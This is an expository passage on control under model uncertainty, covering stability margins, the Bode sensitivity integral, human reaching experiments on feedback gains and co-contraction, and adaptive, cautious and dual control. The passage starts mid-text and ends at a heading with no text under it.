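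Discounting can hide the problem too. In *The Effects of Discounted Cost on the Uncertainty Threshold Principle*, Ku, Athans and Varaiya (1977) gave later costs less weight than earlier ones, as is usual in economics and common in reinforcement learning. This raises the highest level of uncertainty at which an optimal rule exists, but it doesn't make the system easier to stabilize. In the doubling system with σ² = 0.4, if each step's cost counts for 80 percent as much as the previous step's, an optimal rule exists, but the average squared error under that rule still grows by at least 14 percent per step. Ku and colleagues therefore recommend checking stability separately.

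Doing nothing is a safe response to doubt only if the system stays put by itself. If the sign of b is unknown in the doubling system, doing nothing still gives the best worst case over a single step, but doing nothing at every step guarantees a disaster because the state keeps doubling.

### Behaviour that the model leaves out

A delay that the model omits, like the late measurements in the earlier example, limits how high the gain can be. In the running example with b = 1, suppose the controller receives each measurement d steps late and treats it as current. The error then follows x(t+1) = x(t) - K·x(t-d), and it decays to zero only if K is below 2·sin(π/(4d + 2)).

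| Delay in steps | Largest stable gain | Gain allowed by the small-gain condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.618 | 0.5 |

With a delay of two steps, the highest gain that keeps the swings from growing is 0.618, exactly the gain that was optimal with no delay. At that gain, an error that has stood at 10 goes to 3.8, -2.4, -8.5 and -10.9, comes back up to about 11, and keeps swinging forever. Any higher gain makes the swings grow, so every controller in the earlier table whose gain had been raised to guard against disturbances would fail. If the designer knew about the delay, the controller could add its last two actions to the late measurement to get the exact current error, and safely use 0.618 again.

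The last column of the table comes from the small-gain theorem, which engineers use when they can put an upper bound on the size of a model's error without knowing its form. The theorem works frequency by frequency, where a higher frequency means a faster change. In the running example, the slowest disturbance is a steady push and the fastest reverses direction at every step.

Suppose the controller applies an action and the real system responds differently from the model. The difference acts on the system like an extra action the controller didn't choose. The controller reacts to its effects, that reaction also has an unpredicted part, and the cycle repeats. At each frequency, the model's relative error and the closed-loop response determine how the extra action changes from one cycle to the next. The closed-loop response is the size of the controller's reaction to one unit of extra action.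 If the product of the two stays below 1 at every frequency, each extra action is smaller than the last and the system remains stable.

A one-step delay causes no relative error when the push is steady, because a late measurement of a constant is still correct. When the push reverses at every step, the late measurement has the wrong sign, so the relative error is 2. The closed-loop response at that frequency is K/(2 - K). Multiplying it by the relative error gives 2K/(2 - K), which is below 1 if K is below 2/3.

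The true limit is 1, so the condition is stricter than it needs to be. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese explain in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control* that the condition uses only the size of the model error, not its timing. A gain that meets the condition keeps the system stable under every stable error of the permitted size, including many that aren't delays. Frazzoli also proves the converse, that if the product exceeds 1 at some frequency, one can construct an error within the permitted size that makes the system unstable. The theorem is therefore exact for the set of possible errors as a whole, but it can require a much lower gain than a particular error does.

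Since models are usually least reliable for fast changes, passing the test doesn't require a lower gain at every frequency. The robot arm can correct a slow sag firmly while responding weakly to fast vibrations, where its model of the motors and joints is unreliable.

### Optimal controllers with almost no margin

Optimality alone does not guarantee protection against model error. The optimal gain of 0.618 in the running example tolerates a large error in b, but that controller measures the system's state directly. Many controllers have to estimate part of the state from noisy measurements, usually with a Kalman filter, an algorithm that combines each measurement with the model's prediction. Engineers had proved that continuous-time optimal controllers have generous stability margins when they measure the full state, but did not know whether any guarantee still held when a filter was added.

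In 1978, John Doyle gave a counterexample showing that a controller can be optimal for its model and still become unstable when the model is slightly wrong. His system has two variables, one action and one noisy measurement, and both the controller and the filter are optimal for the model. The system is unstable if the action is stronger than the model assumes by a fraction 1/(d·f), where d depends on how much noise the designer assumes and f on how heavily the designer penalizes errors. Both numbers are always above 4, so an action 6.25 percent too strong is enough to cause instability, whatever the designer's settings.

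The margin gets thinner as the assumed disturbances get larger or the penalty on errors gets heavier. Doyle remarked that engineers had often regarded these adjustments as ad hoc ways to make a design less sensitive. A designer unsure of the model might well have assumed more noise to be safe, but in Doyle's example that strengthens the corrections and leaves less room for the model to be wrong. Doyle claimed that designers have to test each such controller, not that all of them are fragile.

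### What a high gain costs at other frequencies

Even with a perfect model, feedback can't reduce the effect of every disturbance. In the running example with a gain of 1, feedback reduces the error from a disturbance that takes more than six steps to repeat, but increases the error from a faster one. It doubles the effect of a push that reverses at every step. A gain of 1.5 would quadruple the effect of that push, while a gain of 0.2 would increase it by only 11 percent.

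Hendrik Bode found the general law. Take the ratio of the error with feedback to the error without it, which engineers call the sensitivity, and average its logarithm over all frequencies. In the running example, the average is zero for every stabilizing gain. Each reduction at one frequency comes with an increase at another. For the system that doubles its error, the average is the logarithm of 2, so there the increases always outweigh the reductions. For systems in continuous time, the law takes the form

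∫ ln|S(ω)| dω = π × (the sum of the growth rates of the unstable modes),

where S is the sensitivity, ω is the frequency, and the integral runs from zero to infinity.

Stein (2003) compares a control designer to someone digging a ditch, who can move the dirt but never get rid of it. In theory, the designer could spread the dirt thinly over an unlimited range of high frequencies. But this would require precise control at those frequencies, and no physical system allows it above a certain limit, which Stein calls the available bandwidth, so all the dirt has to fit below that limit.

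Stein uses this to explain why short sticks are harder to balance than long ones. A person can control a stick's motion up to about 2 cycles per second. With the mass at the top, a one-metre stick falls slowly enough that the sensitivity needs to be only about 2 across that range. For a 10 cm stick it is about 12, so a tiny mistake is enough to drop the stick. No improvement in the control method can remove this limit.

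Aircraft designers have run into this problem as well. The X-29, a research aeroplane with forward-swept wings, was so unstable that its control teams argued for years about why they couldn't meet a military standard for stability margins. *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* (Grauer, 2025) revisits Stein's calculation, which gives a peak sensitivity of about 1.73. Guaranteeing the required 45 degrees of phase margin (a tolerance for extra lag) needs a peak of about 1.31 or less. Grauer disagrees with Stein about where the available bandwidth came from, because the aeroplane's structure began to vibrate at about 70 radians per second, not 40. Even with 70 in the formula, the peak is 1.37, which is still too high. The X-59, NASA's new quiet supersonic aircraft, had similar difficulties, and its engineers set lower margin requirements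 to suit its mission.

A cautious design can have this kind of drawback too. Tetlow and von zur Muehlen derived gentler interest-rate rules that guard against the worst case, but the losses from doing so were concentrated in fluctuations at the speed of ordinary business cycles, which policymakers usually care about most.

### Which way the gain moves

An agent that knows only that its predictions are failing can't tell whether to raise or lower its gain. If the robot's hand sags, the cause may be a heavy cup, a motor whose strength varies, or a delayed sensor. The gains in the table are from the running example unless another system is listed.

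| What is in doubt | Effect on the best gain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The next shock, with known odds | None | 0.618 at any noise level |
| Shocks with unknown odds, worst case | Higher | 0.758 at γ² = 4, approaching 1 |
| How much of the error carries over, with known odds | Higher | 0.781 at a variance of 0.5 |
| The strength of actions, with known odds | Lower | 0.414 at a variance of 1 |
| The strength of actions, range known, worst case | Lower, higher or unchanged, depending on the midpoint of the range | In Barlevy's model, a move of 6.67 for 0.5 to 2.5, and 14.29 for 0.2 to 1.2 |
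| The sign of the effect, single decision, worst case | Zero | In Barlevy's model, no move at all |
| The strength of actions when the error doubles each step | Slightly lower, until no gain works | 1.547 at a variance of 0.2, none from 1/3 |
| Whether measurements arrive late | Lower ceiling | Below 1 for one step, below 0.618 for two |
| The dynamics of an economic model, worst case | Lower | Tetlow and von zur Muehlen's rule, close to actual policy |

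## What do people do when their model of a movement fails?

People also have to react to failed predictions before they know the cause. The brain has an internal model of the arm, a world model that predicts how the hand will move in response to a command. When someone lifts a milk carton that turns out to be empty, the hand flies up because the model included the weight of the milk. Movement researchers deliberately cause failures like this and measure how strongly people correct the resulting errors.

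### How to measure a person's gain

In a typical experiment, a person holds the handle of a robot and reaches for a target 15 to 25 cm away. A screen hides the arm and shows a cursor where the hand is. The robot can let the hand move freely or push it according to a rule called a force field. A common force field pushes the hand sideways, with more force the faster the hand moves.

To measure the gain, the experimenters create an error of a fixed size on a few randomly chosen reaches, because a large correction in an ordinary reach can come from either a high gain or a large error. They may shift the cursor sideways for a quarter of a second while the robot holds the hand on a straight path. The person involuntarily pushes against the robot to bring the cursor back, and a sensor records the force. The experimenters use only the force from about 180 to 230 milliseconds after the shift, before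 voluntary responses start. Alternatively, the robot knocks the arm with a fixed torque, and the experimenters record the muscle reflexes and how far the hand moves.

Both methods measure the combined effect of how much weight the brain gives the new sensory signal and how strongly it corrects the error it estimates. In the running example, a controller with a gain K of 0.618 that gives a new measurement half weight responds to a sudden error of 1 with an action of 0.31. If it raises that weight to 0.8, the action becomes 0.49, although K hasn't changed.

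### When a force field appears and disappears

Franklin, Wolpert and Franklin (2012), in *Visuomotor feedback gains upregulate during the learning of novel dynamics*, tested eight people. Each made 542 reaches with no force field, then 1,626 in a field that pushed the hand sideways with about 7 newtons, then another 542 without it. The response to the cursor shift rose sharply in the first 36 reaches in the field, then fell as people learned to reach straight again.

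When the robot switched the field off, the response rose again. People still expected the push, so their hands veered off in the opposite direction. This suggests that the gain rises because the model is wrong, even when the new environment is easier than the old one. The test statistics imply a large effect, with the stage of the experiment accounting for roughly 70 percent of the variation in the response, leaving aside stable differences between people.

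Tense muscles respond more strongly to being stretched, so the field may have raised the response just by making the muscles work harder. To test this, Franklin and colleagues had ten people reach against a steady sideways push of 2, 4 or 6 newtons. The response to the cursor shift didn't change significantly. In the main experiment, the response grew with the size of people's errors, while the variability of their movements had no detectable effect of its own. Franklin and colleagues attribute the rise to uncertainty about the model, which they inferred from the circumstances rather than measured.

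### After a single push

People respond more strongly after only a few errors. *Robust Control in Human Reaching Movements* (Crevecoeur, Scott and Cluff, 2019) compared human reaches with those of an H-infinity controller. *Reaching movements with robust or stochastic optimal control models* (Crevecoeur, 2019) describes the simulations, in which guarding against the worst case raised the controller's gains, so the simulated arm moved to the target faster and responded more vigorously to pushes.

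In two experiments, force fields that pushed to the left or right appeared unpredictably among ordinary reaches. After a single disturbance, people moved faster and had stronger reflexes on the reaches that followed, which reduced the effect of later pushes in either direction. This suggests that they had not merely learned to expect the same push again, since that would have left them worse protected against a push the other way.

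Maurus and colleagues used disturbances that were unpredictable even within a single reach. A robot applied a torque to the elbow that changed to a new random value every 25 milliseconds. The average was zero, and the standard deviation was 1 newton-metre, or 2 in the more variable condition.

| Experiment | What changed | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 people, one level of variability | Higher peak speed | 3.1 |
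| | Smaller displacement by a fixed knock | 2.5 to 2.9 |
| 28 people, two levels | Higher peak speed in undisturbed reaches | 3.4 |
| | Smaller displacement by a fixed knock | 2.3 to 2.8 |
| | Stronger reflexes in the elbow flexors when stretched | 1.2 to 1.5 |
| 26 people, two levels | More force in response to a cursor shift | 2.7 to 3.1 |

In the experiments with two levels, the effect sizes measure a trend from no disturbance through low to high variability. Each is about twice the ratio of the average change to its spread across people, so the very large values show that nearly everyone changed in the same direction but are less informative about how much they changed. In the cursor test, a stiffer arm doesn't help to correct a cursor that has moved on a screen, so the stronger response must involve the nervous system's feedback.

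It's less clear which theory of control this graded response supports. The torques had stable probabilities that people could have learned, and in the running example, noise of that kind doesn't change the best gain, which stays at 0.618. An H-infinity controller with a fixed γ wouldn't change its gain either. Maurus and colleagues propose that people move along a continuum between efficient and robust control, which would amount to lowering γ as the disturbances grow. Risk-sensitive control also produces a graded rise in gain, because its gain depends on the noise. Alternatively, people may have relied more on their senses, just as a Kalman filter gives measurements more weight when random pushes get larger. But that alone wouldn't explain why they moved faster on undisturbed reaches.

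### Stiffness set in advance

People can also prepare for a push by co-contraction, tensing muscles that pull a joint in opposite directions. The pulls cancel, so the joint stays in place but becomes harder to move either way.

Berret, Verdel and colleagues (2024), in *Co-contraction embodies uncertainty*, calculated when this is worth the effort. In their simplest model, the rate of change of the position x is

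f - k·x + ξ,

where f is a force planned in advance, k is the stiffness and ξ is a push of 1 that arrives with probability α. If the push never comes, the person needs no preparation. If it always comes, f = -1 cancels it exactly. The best stiffness is zero in both cases. If the push comes half the time, f = -0.5 is right on average but leaves an unbalanced force of half a unit on every attempt. Stiffness limits the displacement to 0.5/k, whichever way that force points.

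This result differs from the one for known noise in the running example, even though the odds of a push are also known. With feedback, more noise increases the effort in the same proportion as the errors. A person who tenses up in advance makes the effort whether or not a push comes. More noise therefore increases the benefit of tensing up but not the effort, so it is worth being stiffer.

To test the model, Berret and colleagues asked 16 people to flex a wrist towards a target in about half a second while wearing a robotic exoskeleton. In each block of 100 movements, the robot pushed with a probability of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The push came so late in the movement that people could not wait for it and still react in time. The experimenters measured muscle activity from 150 milliseconds before the push to 20 milliseconds after it, which was too early to include any reaction.

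After a correction for movement speed, co-contraction was higher at all three intermediate push probabilities than when the push never came (d above 0.94) or always came (d above 1.2). The probability of a push had a large overall effect (η² = 0.55). If people simply tensed up more when pushes were more frequent, co-contraction would have been highest when the push was certain.

Berret and colleagues conclude that co-contraction tracks uncertainty. Their experiment is better evidence that co-contraction differs between certain and uncertain pushes than that it closely matches the amount of uncertainty, because the three uncertain blocks had nearly the same variance. The variance of the push, α(1 - α), is 0.19 at probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75, and 0.25 at a probability of 0.5. Berret and colleagues also point out that H-infinity control predicts higher feedback gains but not co-contraction.

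*Human Impedance Modulation to Improve Visuo-Haptic Perception* (2024) provides a counterexample to the claim that any type of uncertainty calls for co-contraction. When people tracked a target on a screen, they tensed their muscles less as the target became visually noisier, and more as physical disturbances of the hand became stronger. Holding the hand firmly on a target helps only if the person knows where the target is. Franklin and colleagues argued similarly in 2012 that uncertainty about the arm's dynamics should raise the feedback gains of reflexes, while sensory uncertainty should lower them.

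Poor vision can still call for more stiffness if it keeps people from seeing their hand. *Stochastic Optimal Feedforward-Feedback Control for Partially Observable Sensorimotor Systems* (2026) simulates movements with co-contraction and feedback gains optimized together. In a force field that pushes the hand away from a straight path more strongly the further it strays, the best plan used much more co-contraction without vision than with it.

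### An early surge and a tuned gain

In the 2012 experiment, people had learned to move straight after more than 1,600 reaches in the force field, but they still responded more strongly to the cursor shift than before the field appeared. The experiment didn't explain why. Perhaps practice couldn't remove all the uncertainty the field created, or perhaps people had learned that this environment requires a higher gain.

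Franklin, Wolpert and Franklin (2017), in *Rapid visuomotor feedback gains are tuned to the task dynamics*, tested the second possibility with 17 people in three experiments. Steady loads of 3 to 13 newtons against the direction of the reach again made no significant difference to the response. Fields that resisted movement more strongly produced larger responses. The response was smallest when the robot kept the hand on a straight line, preventing sideways errors, and largest when the field amplified sideways movement. The test statistics imply that the strength of the resistance accounts for about 43 percent of the relevant variation and the sideways stability for about 50 percent.

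In the last experiment, the field resisted movement in only one sideways direction. When it resisted movement to the left, people pushed harder if a cursor shift required a leftward correction, but not if it required a rightward one. The hand's acceleration was roughly equal in both directions, so the extra force mainly overcame the resistance. The difference in force was clear between 230 and 300 milliseconds after the shift, when some of the response may be voluntary. It narrowly missed statistical significance in the earlier, involuntary window, although a separate analysis found that the responses began to diverge after about 160 to 170 milliseconds.

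Knowledge of the dynamics could produce this pattern, but a general response to uncertainty would not. In the running example, if b drops from 1 to 0.5, the best gain rises from 0.618 to 0.781 for a controller that knows the new value exactly. A person's gain can therefore rise because they have learned the new dynamics, even if they are no longer uncertain about them.

Franklin and colleagues propose that two processes add together to set the feedback gains. When the model first fails, a reactive process quickly raises gains in a general, probably default pattern. Meanwhile, a predictive process learns the new dynamics and slowly tunes the gains to suit them. This would explain why responses to vision rise sharply and then fall, while an earlier study found that stretch reflexes grow gradually during learning. It also fits the finding that people end up with similar gains whether a field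 appears suddenly or builds up slowly.

This account fits the experiments better than the idea that people raise their gain as uncertainty grows. That idea explains the surges when a field appears and disappears, but not the different gains for left and right or the lower stiffness with a blurry target. The reactive half of the account may have a simpler explanation. The early surge followed the size of the errors, so a rule such as "correct harder after a large miss" could produce it without any estimate of how reliable the model is.

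### Effort, delay and noise

Co-contraction uses energy even when nothing pushes the arm, which is probably why people relax as they learn. Stronger responses to vision use very little energy, so Franklin and colleagues suggest that people reduce them because a hand that reacts strongly to every visual change will also react to distractions.

Delay causes more trouble. Crevecoeur and Scott (2014), in *Beyond Muscles Stiffness*, knocked the elbows of 15 people and asked them to return to a target within 600 or 300 milliseconds. The 300-millisecond limit made them correct harder, and their typical return time fell from 400 to 270 milliseconds, but their success rate also fell, from 95 to 49 percent.

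Muscle's springiness could help only a little, because it provides high stiffness for less than about 5 degrees of elbow movement, and these knocks moved the elbow by 12 to 15 degrees on average. When the experimenters told people to tense their muscles, the path of the elbow hardly changed for the first 85 milliseconds. Crevecoeur and Scott therefore think that the later benefit came mostly from stronger reflexes. *Agonist-antagonist muscular co-contraction improves rapid corrective responses* raises a related problem with the classic estimates of muscle stiffness, which included the effects of reflexes because they used measurements taken more than 200 milliseconds after a push.

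Nerve signals take around 50 milliseconds to produce the faster corrections. In Crevecoeur and Scott's simulations, a controller could match human speed only if it used an internal model to estimate the arm's current position from delayed signals. A robust controller without this step tolerated errors in its model better but corrected more slowly. So people who respond to a failed model with fast, strong corrections still rely on a model to time them.

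Noise also limits stiffness. Stronger muscle commands are more variable, and when Berret and colleagues added random errors that grew with the command, the best stiffness generally fell. Uncertainty about b lowers the best gain in the running example for the same reason.

### Why people sped up

People sped up when the robot started pushing, though a timid person might be expected to slow down. This follows from the control theory. The distance to the target is itself an error, so a higher gain both resists pushes and brings the hand to the target faster.

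*Different Control Strategies Drive Interlimb Differences in Performance and Adaptation* reports that people moved both arms faster, by a similar amount, after random force fields began to appear. When the field was consistently present, people predicted it less accurately with their nondominant arm than with their dominant one. But they moved the nondominant arm faster and pushed harder with it, and it strayed about as far from the path as the dominant arm did. Stronger corrections seem to have made up for the poorer model.

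People can also protect themselves by changing their plan. Babič, Kunavar and colleagues (2025), in *Success-efficient/failure-safe strategy for hierarchical reinforcement motor learning*, had 20 people stand up from a squat while a machine pulled them backwards. After a failure, people leaned further against the pull. Once they had succeeded several dozen times, the machine stopped pulling without warning, and none of the 20 stood up without taking a step to steady themselves. Leaning helps against a pull in one direction but is dangerous when the pull is absent, whereas stiffness helps in both cases.

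The rules of these experiments also discouraged other kinds of caution. In the reaching experiments, people had to hit the target within a time limit, so slowing down or stopping counted as failure. Babič and colleagues counted a step as a failure too, although they note that people often step to keep their balance in everyday life.

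## What happens when a controller changes its gain as it learns?

People retune their corrections over hundreds of reaching movements. Engineers have built controllers that change their own gain since the 1950s, when aircraft began to fly in such a wide range of conditions that no single fixed gain suited them all. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces adaptive control back to the autopilots of that period.

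Controllers change their gain during operation in two main ways. In gain scheduling, engineers compute a gain for each operating condition beforehand, and the controller selects one using a measurement such as airspeed. In adaptive control, the controller computes its own gain from estimates it makes while running.

Suppose the running example describes an aircraft whose control surfaces have more effect the faster it flies, so that b is 0.5 at low speed and 3.5 at high speed. The best gains are 0.781 at low speed and 0.266 at high speed. A schedule stores both numbers, and engineers can test each one before the first flight. But the schedule relies on the airspeed sensor to choose between them. If the sensor jams at the low reading, the controller uses 0.781 at high speed and the error grows by 73 percent per step.

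A robot arm with a scale in its wrist can schedule its gain on the weight of a cup, but often no sensor measures what has changed. Nothing on the arm measures how worn a motor is, for example, so an adaptive controller has to infer the wear from the arm's errors. An early method, the MIT rule of 1958, keeps moving the gain in the direction that reduces the squared error, much as machine learning adjusts a neural network's weights. Engineers soon found that the rule could make a system unstable, and during the 1970s they developed rules with proofs of stability.

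### A gain that only rises

Those proofs assumed that the designer knew how many integrations separate an action from its effect on the output. Real systems have fast dynamics that nobody models, so the true number is usually higher than the designer assumes. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) showed in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that these dynamics can make an adaptive controller unstable.

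According to the designer's model, the output y of their system follows

dy/dt = -y + 2u.

In reality, the action u passes through a fast extra stage first, which delays slow changes by about 0.13 seconds. The controller applies u = -K·y plus a multiple of the command, and adjusts K so that y behaves like a chosen reference model. If the designer's model were right, K = 1 would give a perfect match. The rule for adjusting the gain is

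dK/dt = y × (y - the reference model's output).

In the simplest simulation, the command is zero and a constant disturbance adds 3 to the output. The reference model's output is also zero, so dK/dt = y². A square is never negative, so the gain can only rise. Feedback shrinks the output to 3/(1 + 2K) but never to zero, so the rise slows but doesn't stop. If K starts at 0.65, as in the simulation, and the output stays close to 3/(1 + 2K) as K rises, K reaches 10 after about 170 seconds and 17 after about 800.

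The designer's model doesn't predict the instability, because without the extra stage the system is stable at any positive gain. With the extra stage, it becomes unstable above a gain of about 17.03. At that gain, the system can oscillate about 2.6 times per second, and at this frequency the lags delay each correction by half a cycle, so it pushes the output the wrong way. Above the limit, the oscillation grows, which increases y² and makes the gain rise faster. Before the gain reaches the limit, someone watching the output would see it improve steadily, from 1.3 to below 0.1.

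A smaller disturbance only delays the failure. The time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output, so a disturbance one tenth the size takes a hundred times as long to cause it. Rohrs and colleagues give the hum from 60 Hz mains electricity as an example of a small, persistent disturbance that no designer can keep out. They also found that the system can become unstable when the command itself oscillates at the critical frequency. A command at half that frequency did not cause instability, but a disturbance at half the frequency still made the gain drift until the system failed.

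Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues concluded that nobody could use the existing adaptive control algorithms with confidence in practice. When they published a journal version of their paper in 1985, the editor noted that the paper had stirred up discussion for years and added a commentary by Karl Åström. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, describes their counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms.

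The rule for K raises the gain while the error persists, much like the simple rule that could explain why people's gains surged early on. People's errors shrank with practice, but here the error never quite goes away. A higher gain can't remove it, and nothing in the rule detects this.

### Four repairs and what they assume

Annaswamy and Fradkov divide the repairs into two groups. One keeps the adaptation rule and relies on commands varied enough to reveal the right gain, a condition known as persistent excitation. The other changes the rule, an approach they compare to regularisation in machine learning. The table shows three such changes applied to the simulation with the constant disturbance, again on the assumption that the gain drifts slowly.

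| Repair | What changes | Where the gain settles | What the designer must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead zone | Adaptation stops while the error is below a threshold | 2.5 with a threshold of 0.5, 14.5 with 0.1, unstable with 0.05 | How much error disturbances will leave |
| Leakage | The gain decays towards zero at a rate of σK | 2.5 with σ = 0.1, 12.8 with 0.001, unstable with 0.0001 | How strong a pull is enough, and a safe value to pull towards |
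| Projection | The gain cannot pass a fixed bound | At or near the bound | A bound high enough for the task and low enough for the missing dynamics |

Each change also has a drawback. A dead zone stops adaptation when errors are small, even if a poor gain is causing them. Leakage keeps lowering the gain after the disturbance has gone. If the system is unstable without control, the gain can fall too low to stabilise it, and the error then grows until adaptation raises the gain again.

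In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) proved that projection keeps every signal bounded for a class of missing dynamics that includes the counterexample. They set the bound on the gain at 16.7, just under the limit of 17.03. With the oscillating command that had caused instability, the gain drifted for 1,377.5 seconds and then stayed near the bound. When they removed the bound, the system became unstable again.

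But bounded signals can still oscillate badly. At a gain of 16.7, an oscillation takes about 11 seconds to shrink by half and completes nearly 30 cycles in that time. With a constant command of 10, the gain repeatedly reached the edge of its permitted range and fell back. Choosing the bound also requires some knowledge of the dynamics the model leaves out, such as how fast and how well damped they are.

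Excitation works only if the controller is allowed to keep disturbing the system, and the disturbances must be slow enough to avoid the frequencies where the model is wrong. L1 adaptive control, a later design, instead filters the high-frequency part out of the controller's own actions. According to *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, an MIT thesis, practically meaningful stability margins for adaptive systems remained an open problem long after the theory's foundations were laid. The thesis proposes a solution for linear systems whose full state the controller can measure.

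Adaptive control is nevertheless widely used, and Vernade and colleagues combine it with reinforcement learning. In their simulated running robot, a learned policy decides how the joints should move, and adaptive controllers keep each joint following that motion as its dynamics change.

### The cautious controller

The adaptive controllers so far treat their current estimate as the truth. A cautious controller also keeps track of how uncertain the estimate is. Suppose that it estimates b in the running example as b̂, with a variance of p, and that it cares only about the next error. Its problem is then Brainard's, with b̂ as the expected effect of a move and p as the variance of that effect, so the best action is

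u = -(x/b̂) × b̂²/(b̂² + p).

The first factor is the full correction that would be right if b̂ were exact, and the second shrinks it. Ritschel (2025), in *Stochastic Adaptive Control*, a lecture from the Technical University of Denmark, gives the same factor for systems with more unknowns. The size of the reduction depends on the ratio of p to b̂². A variance of 0.25 reduces the action by a fifth when the estimate is 1 and by half when the estimate is 0.5.

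Brainard's policymaker acted only once. Here p is epistemic uncertainty, so the controller's current action affects its later uncertainty. If the noise has variance 1, an action of u raises 1/p by u². Starting from b̂ = 1 and p = 1, an error of 10 leads to an action of 5, and p falls to 0.04. An error of 0.2 leads to an action of 0.1, and p falls only to 0.99.

### How caution switches itself off

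If b also drifts, p grows between actions. A controller that makes small corrections then learns little about b, becomes less certain and makes even smaller corrections, a cycle control engineers call turn-off.

In this example, the error stays at 1 and the estimate at 0.3, p starts at 0.25, and drift adds 0.1 to p after every step. The first action is 0.88. By the tenth, p has risen to 0.67 and the action has fallen to 0.40. The action will keep falling towards zero, because each cautious action can remove at most b̂²x² = 0.09 from p, less than the drift adds. A controller that treated its estimate as exact would apply 3.33 each time and hold p at about 0.16, but it would overshoot badly if the true b were 1.

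Turn-off ends when the error becomes large enough. In this example, an error above 1.05 stops p from growing without limit. So the controller may do almost nothing while noise carries the system away from its target, and then start acting again. The software agent that manages servers could do the same after a new release. If it is unsure how much a server now contributes, it adds one when the queue needs ten, and the effect of one server is hard to distinguish from the queue's normal variation.

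Ritschel concludes that cautious controllers suit systems whose parameters are constant or nearly constant, but not general time-varying systems. This is a problem for anyone who wants a controller to respond to change with caution. If b stays constant, p can only fall, and the caution fades as it should. But the controller most needs fresh data when b keeps changing, and its caution then prevents it from collecting them.

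### Acting in order to learn

In 1960, the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum argued that actions taken to control an uncertain system should both move it towards its target and reveal something about it. He called this dual control. *Adaptive Control*, a set of slides by Bernhardsson and Åström from Lund University, describes it as control that is "directing as well as investigating".

If b in the earlier system, whose error doubles at every step, is equally likely to be 1 or -1 and there is no noise, the estimate b̂ is 0. The cautious controller therefore does nothing, and an error of 10 grows to 20, 40 and 80. If a controller instead tries an action of 1, the next error is 21 or 19, at most one unit more than if it had done nothing. From that result it can determine b exactly and remove the whole error on the following step.

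Noise makes the best size for such a test much harder to calculate. The controller has to plan for every estimate and level of uncertainty it might arrive at, as well as every state the system might reach. In the running example, it has to find the best action for every combination of x, b̂ and p. With 100 values of each, that is a million combinations. Ten unknown parameters would involve ten estimates and 55 variances and covariances. On the last step, learning can no longer improve later actions, so the cautious action is best.

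Wittenmark (2002), in *Adaptive dual control*, calls the full problem computationally intractable and notes that many approximations start from a cautious controller and add probing. Ritschel lists several. The designer can set a minimum size for actions, put a ceiling on p, or add a small test signal to the controller's output. Another option is to subtract a reward for information, λ·p·u², from the average squared error, which gives

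u = -b̂·x / (b̂² + (1 - λ)·p).

With b̂ = 1, p = 0.25 and an error of 10, the action is 8 when λ = 0, the same as the cautious controller's. It is 10 when λ = 1, as if the estimate were exact, and 13.3 when λ = 2. At λ = 5 the reward cancels the penalty on large actions, and the formula gives no finite action. So the same uncertainty about b can make the action smaller or larger than it would be if the estimate were exact, depending on how much the designer values information. When the error is zero, the formula gives an action of zero at any λ below 5, whereas a test signal still produces data.

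### Tossing a coin at full strength

Rantzer (2026), in *Minimax optimal dual control*, solves a worst-case version of this problem exactly. As in H-infinity control, an imaginary opponent picks the disturbances, but here it also picks b, including its sign. The controller knows how the system behaves without control input, that b is constant, and that the size of b lies between 1 and some limit.

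For each possible b, the controller adds up the squared prediction errors it would have produced on the data so far. It then compares the best-fitting value, b̂, with its opposite, -b̂. If b̂ fits better by a large enough margin for the current size of the error, the controller acts as though b̂ were true. Otherwise, it randomises its action. The average of the random action depends on how much better one sign fits than the other, but its mean square is the same as that of a confident action. A coin toss between full corrections in opposite directions meets this requirement, and the coin is fair when there are no relevant data.

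For the doubling system with b equal to 1 or -1, and with penalties of 0.5x² and 0.1u², the rule gives a gain of 1.83. If the error is 10, the first action is 18.3 in a random direction. The error then falls to 1.7 and 0.3 if the direction is right, or rises to 38.3 before falling to 6.7 and 1.2 if it is wrong. In both cases, if no further disturbance arrives, the controller learns the sign of b after one step and stops randomising.

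A test action of 1 worked well without noise but would be useless here, because an opponent could use a disturbance of 2 to make b = 1 look like b = -1. When the sign of b is uncertain, Rantzer's controller acts at full strength in a direction that may be wrong, while the cautious controller barely acts.

Rantzer proves that the total penalty, averaged over the coin tosses, stays below γ² times the total squared disturbance, though a particular run can do worse. For these numbers, the smallest γ² that the theorem allows is about 20.7. No linear controller with constant gains has any such guarantee, because one that stabilises the system for b = 1 makes it unstable for b = -1. But the guarantee depends on b staying the same. If a fault reversed the sign of b after a long period of normal operation, the controller would push the wrong way until the new evidence outweighed the old. A coin toss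 is also a poor way for a robot to choose its action when a person's sleeve has caught on its hand, because with these numbers the unlucky outcome almost quadruples the error.

### A schedule that runs on doubt

Another approach is to choose among controllers designed in advance. *Cautious hierarchical switching control of stochastic linear systems*, by Campi, Hespanha and Prandini, describes a supervisor that does this. Its options range from robust controllers with mediocre performance to high-performance ones that work only for a narrow set of models. The supervisor computes the probability of each model from the data and picks the controller with the lowest average cost under those probabilities. A controller that fails to stabilise a model gets the maximum cost of 1 for that model.

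In the running example, suppose b is either 1 or 3.5 and the list contains gains of 0.27 and 0.618. The higher gain is best for b = 1 but unstable for b = 3.5. Suppose also that the supervisor scores each gain by J/(1 + J), where J is the total cost starting from an error of 1, and prefers the lower average score. With both values of b equally likely, the average is 0.61 for the lower gain and 0.81 for the higher one, so the supervisor starts with 0.27. It switches to 0.618 once the probability that b is 3.5 falls below about 14 percent.

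This works like a gain schedule in which the measured signal is the controller's own uncertainty. It also avoids turn-off in this example, because a gain of zero stabilises neither model and would always get the maximum cost. The supervisor waits between switches, since switching too quickly can make a system unstable even if every controller on the list works on its own. Campi and colleagues prove that the long-run averages of the squared actions and outputs stay finite if the true system is linear, with constant parameters inside a known range.

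### When the new controller spoils its own model

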